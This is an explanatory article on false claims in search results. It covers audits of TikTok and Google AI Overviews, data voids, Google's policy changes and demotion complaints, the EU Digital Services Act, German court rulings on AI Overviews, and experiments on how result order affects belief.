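Each of these methods depends at some point on a person's judgment of what is true or whom to trust. According to the University of Waterloo's *Computer scientists create new search systems to limit COVID-19 misinformation*, Vera uses data from the World Health Organization and other verified information to rank, promote and sometimes exclude articles. Carragher and colleagues relied on a website that rates news outlets, and the unreliable sites that had a political label were overwhelmingly labeled "extreme right". They adjusted their traffic model to reduce the political skew and found that the method worked about as well. This result doesn't show whether the ratings were fair, and people who disagree with the raters have little reason to accept the ranking.

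Even a fair judgment can go out of date. Suppose a trial overturns the accepted answer to a medical question. The first pages to report it will contradict almost everything already on the web, so a system that predicts answers from existing pages will predict the old answer with high confidence. In the earlier example, Vakili Tahami and colleagues' formula cut a dissenting page's score to 4% of its original value. It would do the same to a correct report of the new trial. Relying on a site's reputation doesn't solve this, since a trusted site may be slow to update.

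These are strong objections to giving every page on the web a truth score. They are much weaker for questions like whether antibiotics cure colds, where the evidence is overwhelming and medical bodies agree. An engine could rank by correctness only for a list of settled questions and rank everything else as before. Somebody would still have to draw up the list, but deciding that a question is settled is easier to defend than judging every page. The list should come from medical bodies, because a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. It would also need regular review and would miss most of the unusual questions people ask.

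For open questions, an engine could show the disagreement by placing the best page on each side near the top. A score like the one in *+VeriRel*, which rewards evidence for or against a claim, would suit this well. Using it on settled questions would be a mistake, because it would rank pages claiming that antibiotics cure colds alongside pages with evidence that they don't.

Site owners could also have a right of appeal, but they would need to be given a reason that they can dispute. TREC's topics include one, because each official answer has a link to the evidence behind it. A doctor whose page ranks low for recommending an ankle brace for Achilles tendonitis could read the cited study and argue that it is wrong or out of date. The doctor would have much less to dispute if the page ranked low because a classifier counted its style definitions. Appeals would also come only from owners who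 noticed the drop. In the example where a detector flags 98 true pages and 18 false ones, most owners of the true pages might never find out, and neither would the people searching for that information.

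## False claims in live search results, and what companies and courts have done

To find out how often a live search engine returns false claims, people outside the company have to run searches and label the results, which researchers call an audit. They can't score the engine on a fixed set of pages, as TREC's organisers could with any ranker, because the engine's pages and ranker change all the time.

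### How an audit works

The auditor first chooses queries, often from forums or lists of popular searches. A program runs the queries and saves the results. Because an engine may tailor its results to the person searching, many auditors use sock puppets, which are accounts they create for the study. People or a language model then label each result using a written definition of misinformation.

An auditor's choice of queries can affect the measured rate of false results more than anything the engine does. Suppose 54% of the results are false for one kind of query and 7% for another. An auditor who runs equal numbers of both will report about 30%. If only one real search in a hundred is of the first kind, about 7.5% of the results real users get are false. Auditors rarely know the true mix, because the engine's operator keeps the logs.

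An audit also can't show which part of the engine ranked a false page first. Raters may have rated similar pages highly, users may have clicked on the page, or the index may have contained nothing better. The company could switch off one signal and rerun the query, but an outsider sees only the final list.

### Earlier audits of web search

In 2015 Andrea Ballatore studied how search engines presented 15 conspiracy theories, including chemtrails, the belief that aircraft trails come from a secret programme to modify the weather. Google responded to such criticism by demoting chemtrail results, according to Kateryna Kasianenko, Ashwin Nagappa and Caroline Gardam in *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories* (2026).

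Aleksandra Urman and colleagues compared five search engines in 2021, using six queries such as "flat earth" and "9/11". Bing, DuckDuckGo, Yahoo and Yandex consistently returned pages that promoted conspiracy theories, but Google didn't. All five draw on the same web, so a shortage of good pages is unlikely to explain the difference.

Kevin Greene and colleagues avoided invented queries by using Microsoft's records of roughly 14 billion pages of Bing results. In their 2024 paper, they found that Bing showed people few unreliable sites, and that most visits to such sites from search came from people looking for those specific sites. This is good evidence that the average search is fairly safe. But they judged whole sites, so a false claim on a respectable site wouldn't count, and an average over billions of searches can hide a bad result for a rare medical question.

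### Breast-cancer searches on TikTok

Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, tested how much a query's wording affects TikTok search results. They set up 30 accounts with the same profile, a 45-year-old woman of moderate health literacy. Over a week in May 2026, the accounts ran 84 queries, which a language model had written using post titles from a breast-cancer forum as examples. They collected up to 25 videos per search, for a total of 9,020 results, and 7,199 of these concerned cancer.

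A second language model classified each video from one screenshot. It flagged videos that promoted a false or unsupported cancer claim that could cause harm, but not videos that only mentioned or corrected such a claim. The table shows the share of cancer-related results that the model flagged.

| Type of query | Noticing symptoms | During treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Medical information ("core needle biopsy breast") | 6.3% | 7.1% |
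| Other patients' stories ("breast cancer not alone") | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Alternative medicine ("breast swelling herbal remedies") | 54.1% | 53.5% |

Everyday language didn't raise the rate, since the queries about patients' stories had the lowest figures. The alternative-medicine queries differ from the others in both the content sought and the wording. A video promising a herbal cure is a relevant result for someone who types "herbal remedies", so a ranker trained on relevance would probably return it. The group also included queries that expressed distrust of doctors without requesting a remedy, such as "avoid biopsy breast lump".

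The large gap between the groups is much more reliable than the low figures. Jamie and colleagues checked the language model against people's labels on 50 videos. It wrongly flagged 3 of the 31 that people considered free of misinformation, or nearly 10%. A similar error rate could produce all the flags in the medical group, although 31 videos are too few to measure the rate well. But no plausible error rate could explain the gap between 7% and 54%.

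TikTok's results were about as bad for women already in treatment as for women who had just noticed a symptom. The researchers call this a safety gap, because a person deciding whether to refuse chemotherapy has more to lose. Among the comments that the program captured, misinformation appeared on 36% of flagged videos, compared with 10% of the other videos.

### Conspiracy queries on Google

For a week in January 2026, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam collected Google's first page of results for searches about chemtrails and "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea that conspiracy theorists describe as a plot to monitor and confine residents. For each topic, they compared neutral queries, such as "15-minute cities", with ones that suggested the searcher believed the conspiracy theory, such as "15 minute city segregation".

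The researchers looked at the ranked links and at Google's AI Overviews, answers that a language model writes from web pages and that Google displays above the other results. The overviews mostly rejected the conspiracy theories, even for suggestive queries, but often called them "misinformation" without explaining why they were wrong. On 15-minute cities, 12.5% of the overviews presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate.

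That figure depends on a difficult judgment. In the example Kasianenko and colleagues quote, the overview describes control as the point "where critics focus their backlash". Some readers would call this an accurate report of what critics think, while others would object that it treats a baseless fear as a legitimate policy argument.

Suggestive queries also returned ranked links to YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, and one overview linked to a conspiracy theorist's book on Amazon. A Google spokesperson replied that the vast majority of overviews are accurate and that they are meant, like ordinary search, "to match content from the web to the words in your query". This is a fair description of relevance, and it explains why a query that assumes a conspiracy tends to return pages that assume it too.

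### What AI Overviews cite

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran the largest of these audits, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They searched for 55,393 trending queries from a location in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026, with a fresh browser each time. Google returned an overview for 13.7% of all queries but for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. Of the 35 queries that began with "can", 34 got an overview, so "can antibiotics cure a cold" probably would too. Overviews appeared for 26.6% of health queries and 7.5% of politics queries.

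The researchers scored each source's credibility from 0 to 1, using a published index that combines expert and crowd ratings of news sites. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407. The overviews' sources averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for the links on the first page. Much of the gap comes from social media and video sites, which supplied half of the first-page links but only 14% of the overviews' sources.

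People mostly read the top of the page, however, and the advantage disappears there. This table compares the two within each query.

| Links compared | First-page links | AI Overview sources |
|---|---|---|
| Top link | 0.777 | 0.740 |
| Top 3 | 0.753 | 0.736 |
| Top 5 | 0.740 | 0.734 |
| Top 10 | 0.696 | 0.730 |
| Whole page | 0.618 | 0.728 |

The first link is, on average, slightly more credible than the sources an overview cites. The scores cover only 60% of the overviews' sources and 49% of the first-page links, because the index leaves out many sites, including brands' own sites. Nearly 30% of the sites the overviews cited didn't appear on the first page, so Google must choose the overviews' sources differently from the links below them.

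An overview can misstate what a credible source says. Xu and colleagues had a language model split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the full text of the cited pages. It found 11.0% of them unsupported. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on 1.4%. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while its sources said the spacecraft would only loop around it.

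The 11% figure measures how often claims lacked support in the cited pages, and it could be too high. The program couldn't read social media posts or videos. If those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also counted as unsupported when the cited page had changed before the program read it. The figure isn't an error rate, because an unsupported claim may be true and a cited page may support a false one. An overview's claim that people should take antibiotics for a cold would count as supported if it cited page A, the false page in the earlier example.

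Health claims did best in this audit, with 94.8% supported, but only 74 of the overviews were about health. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) found much less support in 3,474 medical overviews. A checking program found support for 47.1% of the statements it could compare with their citations. Correcting for the program being stricter than people raised the estimate to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Another fifth of all statements were factual claims with no citation.

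The two studies' results probably differ partly because they checked claims against different text. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it up, while the medical study checked each statement against the text cited for that statement. An overview with true statements but misplaced links would do well on the first test and badly on the second. A patient who clicked one of those links to check a dose would reach a page that doesn't confirm it.

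### Data voids

Search engines sometimes return false pages because they have almost nothing else to return. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term "data void" in 2018 for queries with few or no reliable results, and he and the researcher danah boyd described how people exploit these voids. Hardly anyone searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, before a gunman killed 26 people at a church there in 2017. Searches then surged before reporters had published much, and people with an agenda could fill the results with their own pages. Propagandists can also invent a phrase, publish pages that use it, and get others to search for it.

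A data void occurs when the index has no reliable page that answers a query. Reordering the results then only changes which bad page comes first, so the remedy is for someone to write a good page, or for the engine to warn the user or decline to answer. If a reliable page is in the index but ranked 40th, the ranking has failed, and better labels or a penalty on false pages could correct it.

An audit can help separate poor ranking from a shortage of better results if it records more than the first few results. In the TikTok study's alternative-medicine searches about symptoms, the model flagged 64% of the cancer-related videos in the top five positions and 49% of those in positions 11 to 25. On average, each list had about seven flagged and six unflagged cancer-related videos. A ranker that could recognise the flagged videos would therefore have had enough unflagged ones to fill the top five,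 but not the top ten. For "natural ways to reduce breast lump", 87 of the 94 cancer-related results were flagged, so reordering them would have done very little. TikTok may have had better videos further down the results, which the audit didn't collect.

Soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024, one recommended eating a rock a day, which became one of the company's most ridiculed errors. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, blamed a data void. She said that hardly any serious pages discuss how many rocks to eat, and that the overview had drawn on a satirical article republished by a geological software company. This plausibly explains the ranking, but Google didn't have to generate an answer, and a short list of links would have made the joke easier to spot.

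### "Did the Holocaust occur"

The search result that did most to change Google's policy was about the Holocaust. In December 2016 the journalist Carole Cadwalladr reported in the *Guardian* that Google's top link for "did the Holocaust happen" led to a page on the white supremacist forum Stormfront listing reasons why it supposedly hadn't. Pandu Nayak recalled this case, giving the query as "did the Holocaust occur".

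Google at first left the result in place and explained that ranking a page didn't mean endorsing it. Before the end of the month, it changed its ranking and the denial page lost the top position.

The web had many reliable pages about the Holocaust, but historians seldom publish a page about whether it happened, because the evidence is overwhelming. Deniers publish such pages constantly. The denial page matched the question's words and answered it directly, like page A in the antibiotics example. In that narrow sense there was a data void, limited to this question. Google could fix it through ranking because museums and encyclopedias had already published the facts in other words.

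Ben Gomes, then a vice-president of engineering at Google, announced broader changes in April 2017. He wrote that about 0.25% of daily queries had been returning offensive or clearly misleading content. Google gave its raters more detailed instructions on such pages and adjusted its signals to favour authoritative ones. These changes relied on the credibility of sources rather than on checking whether each page's claims were true.

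### Google's other measures

Nayak told the *Guardian* in 2019 that Google had developed algorithms to recognise events such as mass shootings, when rumours spread quickly, and to give authority more weight in the ranking. This suits a data void in breaking news, where the most recent and closest-matching pages may be the least reliable. However, it will also lower the ranking of an accurate witness's account on an unknown website.

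In 2022 Google began using a language model to check whether other high-quality sources agreed with the text it highlights in featured snippets, the short extracts it sometimes displays above the links. It also trained its systems to recognise questions with a false premise, such as "When did Snoopy assassinate Abraham Lincoln?", and reported showing 40% fewer snippets for them. Its rules for snippets forbid medical content that contradicts scientific consensus. Ordinary links have no equivalent rule, so a page that breaks the snippet rule can still appear among the links below.

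Google has also displayed warnings above thin or unreliable results. In *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), Ronald Robertson and colleagues examined these warnings using 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. About 1% of the queries produced a banner, most often because the results matched the query poorly or were changing quickly. Banners about low quality were especially rare, and they appeared and disappeared even when the results barely changed. In August 2024 they stopped appearing in the researchers' data, although the quality of the results hadn't noticeably changed. Using their own models, the researchers identified 29 to 58 times as many low-quality data voids as Google had marked.

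Google can withhold an AI Overview from a search. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported misleading medical advice in several overviews, and Google removed overviews for some searches about liver blood tests. Removing them one query at a time works for the cases that journalists find, but a slightly different wording may bring the same answer back.

### Complaints of wrongful demotion

Website owners have complained that Google did too much, just as strongly as others have complained that it did too little. In August 2017 the World Socialist Web Site reported that its traffic from Google had fallen by 67% since April, when Gomes announced the changes. It listed twelve other left-wing and anti-war sites with falling search traffic, including AlterNet and Democracy Now!, and accused Google of political censorship. Google denied that it ranked pages by political viewpoint.

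The timing and design of the change both support the complaint, since a signal that favours established sources could easily demote a small site that was right. But interest in political news may also have fallen after the American election, and the figures were an outside company's estimates. Google's critics couldn't separate the effect of the change from that of any drop in interest, for the same reason that auditors can't.

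Joseph Mercola, an osteopath who sells supplements and has published many false claims about vaccines, reported in June 2019 that a Google update had cut his search traffic by about 99%. People who want search engines to act against medical misinformation would count this as a success. But a drop that large would also affect his accurate pages, because a penalty on a whole site doesn't distinguish them from the false ones.

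Conservatives have made similar charges. In 2018 Donald Trump accused Google of rigging the news results for his name against right-wing outlets. *The Economist* tested this in 2019 by predicting how often each outlet should appear in Google's news results, based on its audience and its ratings for accuracy. Right-wing outlets appeared about as often as predicted. If the accuracy ratings are fair, Google added no political penalty, but many of the complainants dispute that they are fair.

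Owners of small specialist sites object to the weight Google gives to well-known names. HouseFresh, which buys and tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that it had lost 91% of its search traffic. It complained that famous magazines now ranked above it while recommending products they showed little sign of having tested. If that account is right, the ranking favoured a publisher's reputation over the accuracy of its recommendations.

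In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, Gabriel Weinberg, announced that the search engine was ranking sites associated with Russian disinformation lower. Many users had chosen the engine because they believed it didn't make such judgments, and they objected even to this narrow demotion.

Website owners have few ways to challenge a lower rank. Google lets them request a review if an employee has penalised their site, but not if an algorithm has lowered its rank. In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers under a policy against spam. The case falls under competition rules for large technology companies and doesn't concern false claims, but it could force Google to explain how it decides on some demotions.

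Auditors seldom check whether a search engine ranks accurate sites too low. They count false pages near the top of the results, so an engine could improve its score by demoting every unfamiliar site. To measure the harm to accurate sites, auditors would have to collect correct pages first and then check where each one ranks.

### The Digital Services Act and fact-checks

The European Union's Digital Services Act places special duties on search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission named Google Search and Bing as the first two in April 2023. Each year they must assess the serious risks their services create, including risks to public health and elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce them, for example by changing their ranking systems. They must also pay for independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission can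 fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

The Act requires a search engine's operator to consider whether its ranking spreads false claims widely enough to endanger public health. It doesn't make the claims illegal or require the operator to remove them, so a page promising that antibiotics cure colds can lawfully stay in the results. The access to data could eventually help with the main weakness of audits, because researchers could study the queries people really type.

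A separate code of practice on disinformation, which became part of the Act's framework in July 2025, includes commitments to work with fact-checkers. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not add fact-checks to search results or use them in ranking, according to Axios' *Google won't add fact checks despite new EU law* (2025). Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the requirement "simply isn't appropriate" for its services. He pointed to Google's record of moderating content during the previous year's elections, according to heise online's *Google does not want to introduce its own fact checks*.

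The code is voluntary, so declining to follow it doesn't by itself break the Act, although Axios presented the refusal as defying a new law. The Commission may still take an unexplained refusal into account when it judges whether a company has done enough about a risk. In June 2025, Google also announced that it would stop displaying some publishers' fact-checks beneath search results, which it had done since 2017.

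Google's position is defensible on practical grounds, because fact-checkers cover only a tiny fraction of the claims on the web and often take days to publish. But these limits wouldn't prevent Google from using fact-checks of old, settled claims, which people keep searching for long after a fact-check appears.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court went further than the Act in a judgment of 28 May, holding Google directly responsible for false statements in its overviews (LG München I, 2026). In January, someone had searched for a Munich publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "yes" and described subscription traps, bills for phone calls that never happened, and frequent name changes.

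Google's system had apparently confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses. The first source in the overview was a law firm's article that mentioned neither company. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, a sworn statement from the German publishers' and booksellers' association confirmed that the two companies had no connection with those businesses. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, by email and through its online form, but a search eight days later produced much the same text.

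Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, as a search engine does. Under earlier rulings by Germany's highest civil court, a search engine operator has to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. The court reasoned that people need search engines to use the internet, and that an operator can't check every page it links to.

The Munich judges declined to apply this to AI Overviews because the text was in Google's own words and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. They also reasoned that people didn't need the overviews to use the web, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. If Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since no other website had made the false claims.

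Google also argued that users know to check the links. The judges replied that the overview read as a complete answer and gave no sign that it might be unreliable. They added that the overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

The court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It rejected the publishers' complaints about two statements. The judges considered one, an allegation that the publishers worked with a debt collector, too mild to make Google prove it true. Neither overview had made the other statement.

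The order is preliminary, and Google was set to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes a company statement repeating the argument the court had rejected, that "people can dig deeper and verify".

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court disagreed. In LG Berlin II (2026), it rejected a perfume seller's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-written answers about imitation scents, reasoning that users understand such answers as summaries of other websites. The law firm Grünecker compares the two cases in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) and considers the Berlin approach closer to the traditional distinction in European law between publishers and intermediaries.

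In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno sees German courts converging on the Munich view. He cites a 2025 Frankfurt decision that accepted such liability in principle, a Hamburg decision about a chatbot, and a May 2026 Hamm ruling that can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. He omits the Berlin decision, so the courts agree less than he suggests. In the United States, companies and individuals have brought similar defamation claims. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* mentions a solar company that sued Google in March 2025 over an invented lawsuit against the company.

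The Munich judges expected Google to be able to compare an overview with its sources. This seems feasible, since the program in Xu and colleagues' audit agreed with human checkers on 98 of 100 test claims. Such a check would probably have caught the false claims about the publishers, but it wouldn't catch a false claim that an overview had copied accurately from its source.

The ruling also depends on someone having grounds to sue. The publishers could sue because the overview damaged their reputation. An overview recommending antibiotics for a cold defames nobody, so a person who took that advice would have to bring a different kind of case and prove that the advice harmed them. The earlier German rulings still protect ordinary ranked links, so if the same advice appeared only on a linked page, this judgment would not require Google to move that page down.

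## How rank changes what people believe

In the antibiotics example, a ranker can put either the false page or the medical review above the other. People are more likely to notice and open the higher result, and they may trust it more because of its position. What they read may then change their decision about taking antibiotics.

Researchers have tested these effects by changing either the order of a fixed set of results or the mix of true and false results. Only changing the order isolates the effect of rank, but a ranker also controls the mix, because it picks the first page of results and few people look further. *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) cites figures from February 2017 in which the first three results drew 62% of clicks and the first page drew 89%.

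### Clicks and trust

People might click high-ranked results because they trust them more. *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) tested this in three online experiments with 3,196 people in the United States. Each person saw a mock page of ten search results for a Covid-19 question, such as whether the vaccines were safe for children. The accurate results were in random order, and for some people a false result replaced one of the top three. Participants clicked the result they would use to answer the question, then rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that particular results were trustworthy.

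Each step down the page lowered the odds of a click on an accurate result by 16%, so the odds for the tenth result were about a fifth of those for the first, even though everyone had to scroll past all ten. Rank didn't affect how much people trusted accurate results, or how relevant they rated them, in any of the three experiments. The researchers suspect that people click high results mainly because it is convenient.

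Participants trusted the results they had clicked more than the others, by 0.69 points. But they gave their ratings after clicking, so some may have been justifying their choice.

Only 2.6% of the people who saw a false result clicked on it, and participants rated false results 1.56 points lower than accurate ones. Seeing a false result didn't lower their trust in the accurate results around it. These findings are less reassuring than they seem because the false results were crude. For the first two experiments, the researchers picked those that test readers had most often recognised as false, and for the third they wrote claims like "Covid is a hoax". In the first experiment, 85% of participants supported vaccination. A false claim that antibiotics cure colds would probably fool more people.

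### Medical decisions

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, measured decisions instead of trust. They asked 60 university students whether each of ten treatments helps, doesn't help or has inconclusive evidence. Each student judged two of the treatments without search results. For each of the other eight, the student got a page of ten results and could open any of them.

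The researchers varied the mix of correct and incorrect results separately from their order. Either eight results were correct and two were incorrect, or the reverse, and the first correct result was at rank 1 or rank 3. They counted a decision as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth, so wrongly answering "inconclusive" was incorrect but not harmful.

| Results | Rank of first correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
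|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect | 3 | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect | 1 | 23% | 35% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct | 3 | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct | 1 | 70% | 6% |

The mix of correct and incorrect results had a large effect. Students who saw mostly incorrect results did worse than students who saw no results, even though one of the top three results was always correct. When asked whether cinnamon helps diabetes, half of the students without results correctly said it doesn't, but none of the 24 who saw mostly incorrect results did. Williams-Ceci and colleagues cite a later study by Song and Jiang in which people who saw more false results also made more wrong medical decisions.

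The effect of order is less certain. When most results were correct, putting the two false ones at the top lowered the share of correct decisions from 70% to 59% and doubled the share of harmful decisions. But across both mixes, the effect of rank was not statistically significant (p = 0.16 for correct decisions and 0.06 for harmful ones). Each row of the table covers only 120 decisions, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

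Rank did appear to change what the students read. *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions* (Abualsaud and Smucker, 2019) re-examined the click records from this experiment. When two false results were at the top of a mostly correct list, students spent an average of 38 seconds on false pages instead of 17, and 67 seconds on correct pages instead of 87.

Abualsaud and Smucker also compared the first and last pages that students opened. This table shows the share of decisions that were correct.

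| Results | First page correct | First page incorrect | Last page correct | Last page incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 71% | 62% | 70% | 55% |
| Mostly incorrect | 29% | 21% | 41% | 18% |

The last page the students opened appeared to influence them more than the first. If so, a reader who opens the false antibiotics page first and the medical review second might still decide correctly. But the students chose what to open and when to stop, and nobody had asked them beforehand what they believed. Someone who already believed in a treatment might have stopped after finding a page that agreed.

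### When only the order changes

The largest experiments on result order are about politics. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) that biased rankings could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. For a 2017 study, Epstein and colleagues recruited 3,600 people in 39 countries and gave them up to 15 minutes on a mock search engine to research David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the main candidates for British prime minister in 2015.

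Everyone had access to the same 30 web pages, listed six at a time. One group saw the pages that most favoured Cameron first, another saw the pages in the opposite order, and a third saw pages favouring each side alternate. The number of people who said they would vote for the candidate favoured by the pages at the top of their list rose by 39.0%.

That percentage measures growth in the number of supporters, not the share of participants who changed their minds. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) used the same measure for opinions about artificial intelligence. Of 246 people who saw a biased order, 124 chose the favoured view before searching and 155 chose it afterwards. The number of supporters rose by 25.0%, but the 31 additional people make up only 13% of the 246 participants.

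Epstein and Li found increases of 30.9% for views on fracking and 17.8% for views on whether people are born gay. The three experiments had 1,137 participants in total and were limited to people who said they had no strong opinion on the topic. These replications are useful, though Epstein also led the original work.

The effect is much smaller among people who know the subject. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig recalculated the results of the 2015 paper's experiment in India, held just before a real election with well-known candidates. Of 2,150 participants, a net 77 moved to the candidate their ranking favoured, a shift of between 2% and 4% of each group. Zweig traces the "20%" in the 2015 paper's summary to a calculation that left out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. The 80% figure Epstein has often quoted came from one of many demographic subgroups, so it could have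 arisen by chance.

Even so, order alone can clearly change opinions. This is consistent with the finding that rank doesn't affect trust, because people read only a few of the pages. In a similar voting experiment, *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* (2022), participants opened about four results on average. If people open four pages out of 30, a sorted list largely determines which side they read. Those pages could then persuade them, even if they don't trust a page more for ranking higher. This would also explain why order mattered less to Pogacar's students, who had both kinds of page among their ten results.

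Epstein's group has suggested a different explanation. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), most searches are for simple facts, and the top result is usually right, so people learn to trust high results and go on trusting them when the question is open. This habit could explain the clicks, but it fits less well with the ratings in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' study, because it should have led people to rate accurate results higher when they appeared near the top.

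### Trust in the ranker

People may trust a search engine as a whole even if they don't trust its first result more than its fifth. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops in Glasgow in which 21 participants examined search results from Wikipedia. They first searched for "famous doctor" with BM25, which returned few relevant pages, and then with monoT5, the neural model that Vera uses to score relevance. MonoT5 returned mostly biographies of doctors, and participants found it far more convincing.

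They then used monoT5 to search for "Tylenol", a painkiller brand. The researchers had altered the entry for an unrelated biography so that it rose from 17th place into the top five. Participants at first accepted the list as genuine, and questioned the biography only after the workshop leaders repeatedly asked them to look more closely. One participant wrote "I thought AI would be wiser" after learning of the manipulation.

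The workshops show that people can overlook an odd result in a list that otherwise looks good. They can't show that monoT5's earlier success caused this, because everyone did the same tasks in the same order and nobody saw the altered result in a BM25 list. The altered result was also an irrelevant biography rather than a false medical claim. Someone really deciding whether to take a drug might read more carefully, but a plausible false claim would also be harder to spot than the biography.

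### Searching to check a news story

Media literacy teachers often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett and colleagues tested this advice in five large studies by comparing people who searched for information about news articles with people who didn't. They found that searching could make people more likely to believe false articles. The studies varied whether people searched but left the order and mix of results to a live search engine, so the effect can't be attributed to rank.

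The words people search with may be part of the problem. In *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*, Elsweiler, Donabauer and colleagues (2025) analysed 765 queries from the last of the five studies, all about misleading articles. For 46.3% of the queries, the person ended up believing the article. These queries shared more words with the article's headline and returned news sites with a lower average reliability score (82.9 out of 100, against 87.3 for people who recognised the article as misleading).

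Suppose a false story has the headline "Forgotten antibiotic ends colds overnight". Searching for those words soon after the story appears could lead to a data void, where most results repeat it. Searching for "do antibiotics work on colds" is more likely to return a health agency's page.

People who correctly rejected an article made more queries (an average of 1.82 compared with 1.53), and later queries tended to return more reliable sites. These are correlations, and someone who already doubts a story may both avoid its wording and search for longer. Elsweiler and colleagues therefore had a language model write queries from different parts of 17 false articles and ran them on Bing. The quality of the results depended on which part of the article the model used, and weak first queries improved when the model rewrote them using the titles and extracts on the results page.

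The researchers then gave real users search tips, but these had limited effect. Reading the whole list of results seemed to help more, probably because it showed people words that weren't in the article.

### Warnings and labels

A search engine could warn people about its ranking instead of changing it. In the 2017 voting study, some participants saw a banner with a warning that the results favoured a named candidate. That candidate's votes rose by 39.0% without a warning, by 22.1% with the banner, and by 13.8% when each result also had a label showing which candidate it favoured. People who saw the warnings also spent more time on lower-ranked results.

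Participants who noticed the bias shifted further towards the favoured candidate than those who didn't if they had seen no warning, but shifted less if they had seen one. Only alternating the two sides in the results eliminated the effect. Alternating is reasonable for two candidates, but not for a settled medical question.

Vaguer warnings have been less effective. Epstein and colleagues describe an experiment by Ludolph and others in which half of the search results opposed vaccination. A general warning about misleading information had little or no effect on people's knowledge and attitudes unless it came with clear facts about vaccines.

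Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested two banners in their third experiment. Google's message that results were "changing quickly" didn't affect trust. The researchers' own message that the sources' reputations were unknown lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on the five-point scale.

An earlier version of the study, *Trustworthiness Evaluations of Search Results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2023), concluded that this banner lowered trust in accurate results but not in misinformation. The published version is more cautious. Trust in false results fell by a similar amount, but too few people had rated them to tell whether the drop was real. The lower trust in accurate results was also partly reasonable, because the researchers had paired every result with a little-known website, so the banner's message was true. A drop in trust in a page from a national health service would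 be more worrying, but this experiment didn't test whether the banner causes one.

The reputation banner may also have encouraged people to look further down the page. Each step down reduced the odds of a click by 14% with that banner, 21% with Google's and 17% with no banner, but neither banner's figure differed significantly from the 17%.

Research on news headlines has had similar results. The 2023 version cites two studies in which general warnings about misinformation made people rate accurate headlines as less believable. In one of the studies, corrections attached to specific false headlines didn't have this effect. But Pennycook and colleagues found that when some headlines carried a warning, people assumed the rest were accurate. If a search engine labels only the false pages it has detected, people could find the ones it missed more believable.

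The most effective labels in the voting study required people to rate every page beforehand. Labeling a page as making a false medical claim would take the same judgment of correctness as demoting it in the ranking.

### From experiments to daily search

Participants in most of these experiments searched once, with a fixed query, on a topic someone else had chosen. At home, people can rephrase a query, and the improvement in later queries suggests that rephrasing helps if they move away from the wording of the false claim. They also recognise some websites, which may affect how much they trust the results. Average trust in accurate results was 3.41 in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' first experiment, which showed the original sources, and 2.81 in the second, which showed unfamiliar ones. The experiments had different participants, so this comparison is only suggestive.

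Prior knowledge also helps, but only somewhat. When most search results were incorrect, students in Pogacar's study were right 34% of the time about treatments they knew well and 20% of the time about the others. Even the better-informed students did no better than students who had seen no results.

The ratio of eight false results to two correct ones in that experiment is realistic for treatments that don't work. Pogacar and colleagues based it on White and Hassan's study of live health searches, in which about 81% of the top ten results described the treatment as helpful. For treatments that do work, a page with eight false results out of ten would be much less typical.

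Daily use could also make the effects larger. The experiments on result order measured opinions right after one search, but real users may see the same slant many times. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)* (2025) found that repeated exposure to similarly biased content shifted opinions more than a single exposure did. However, an opinion formed in 15 minutes about an unfamiliar candidate may fade within days.

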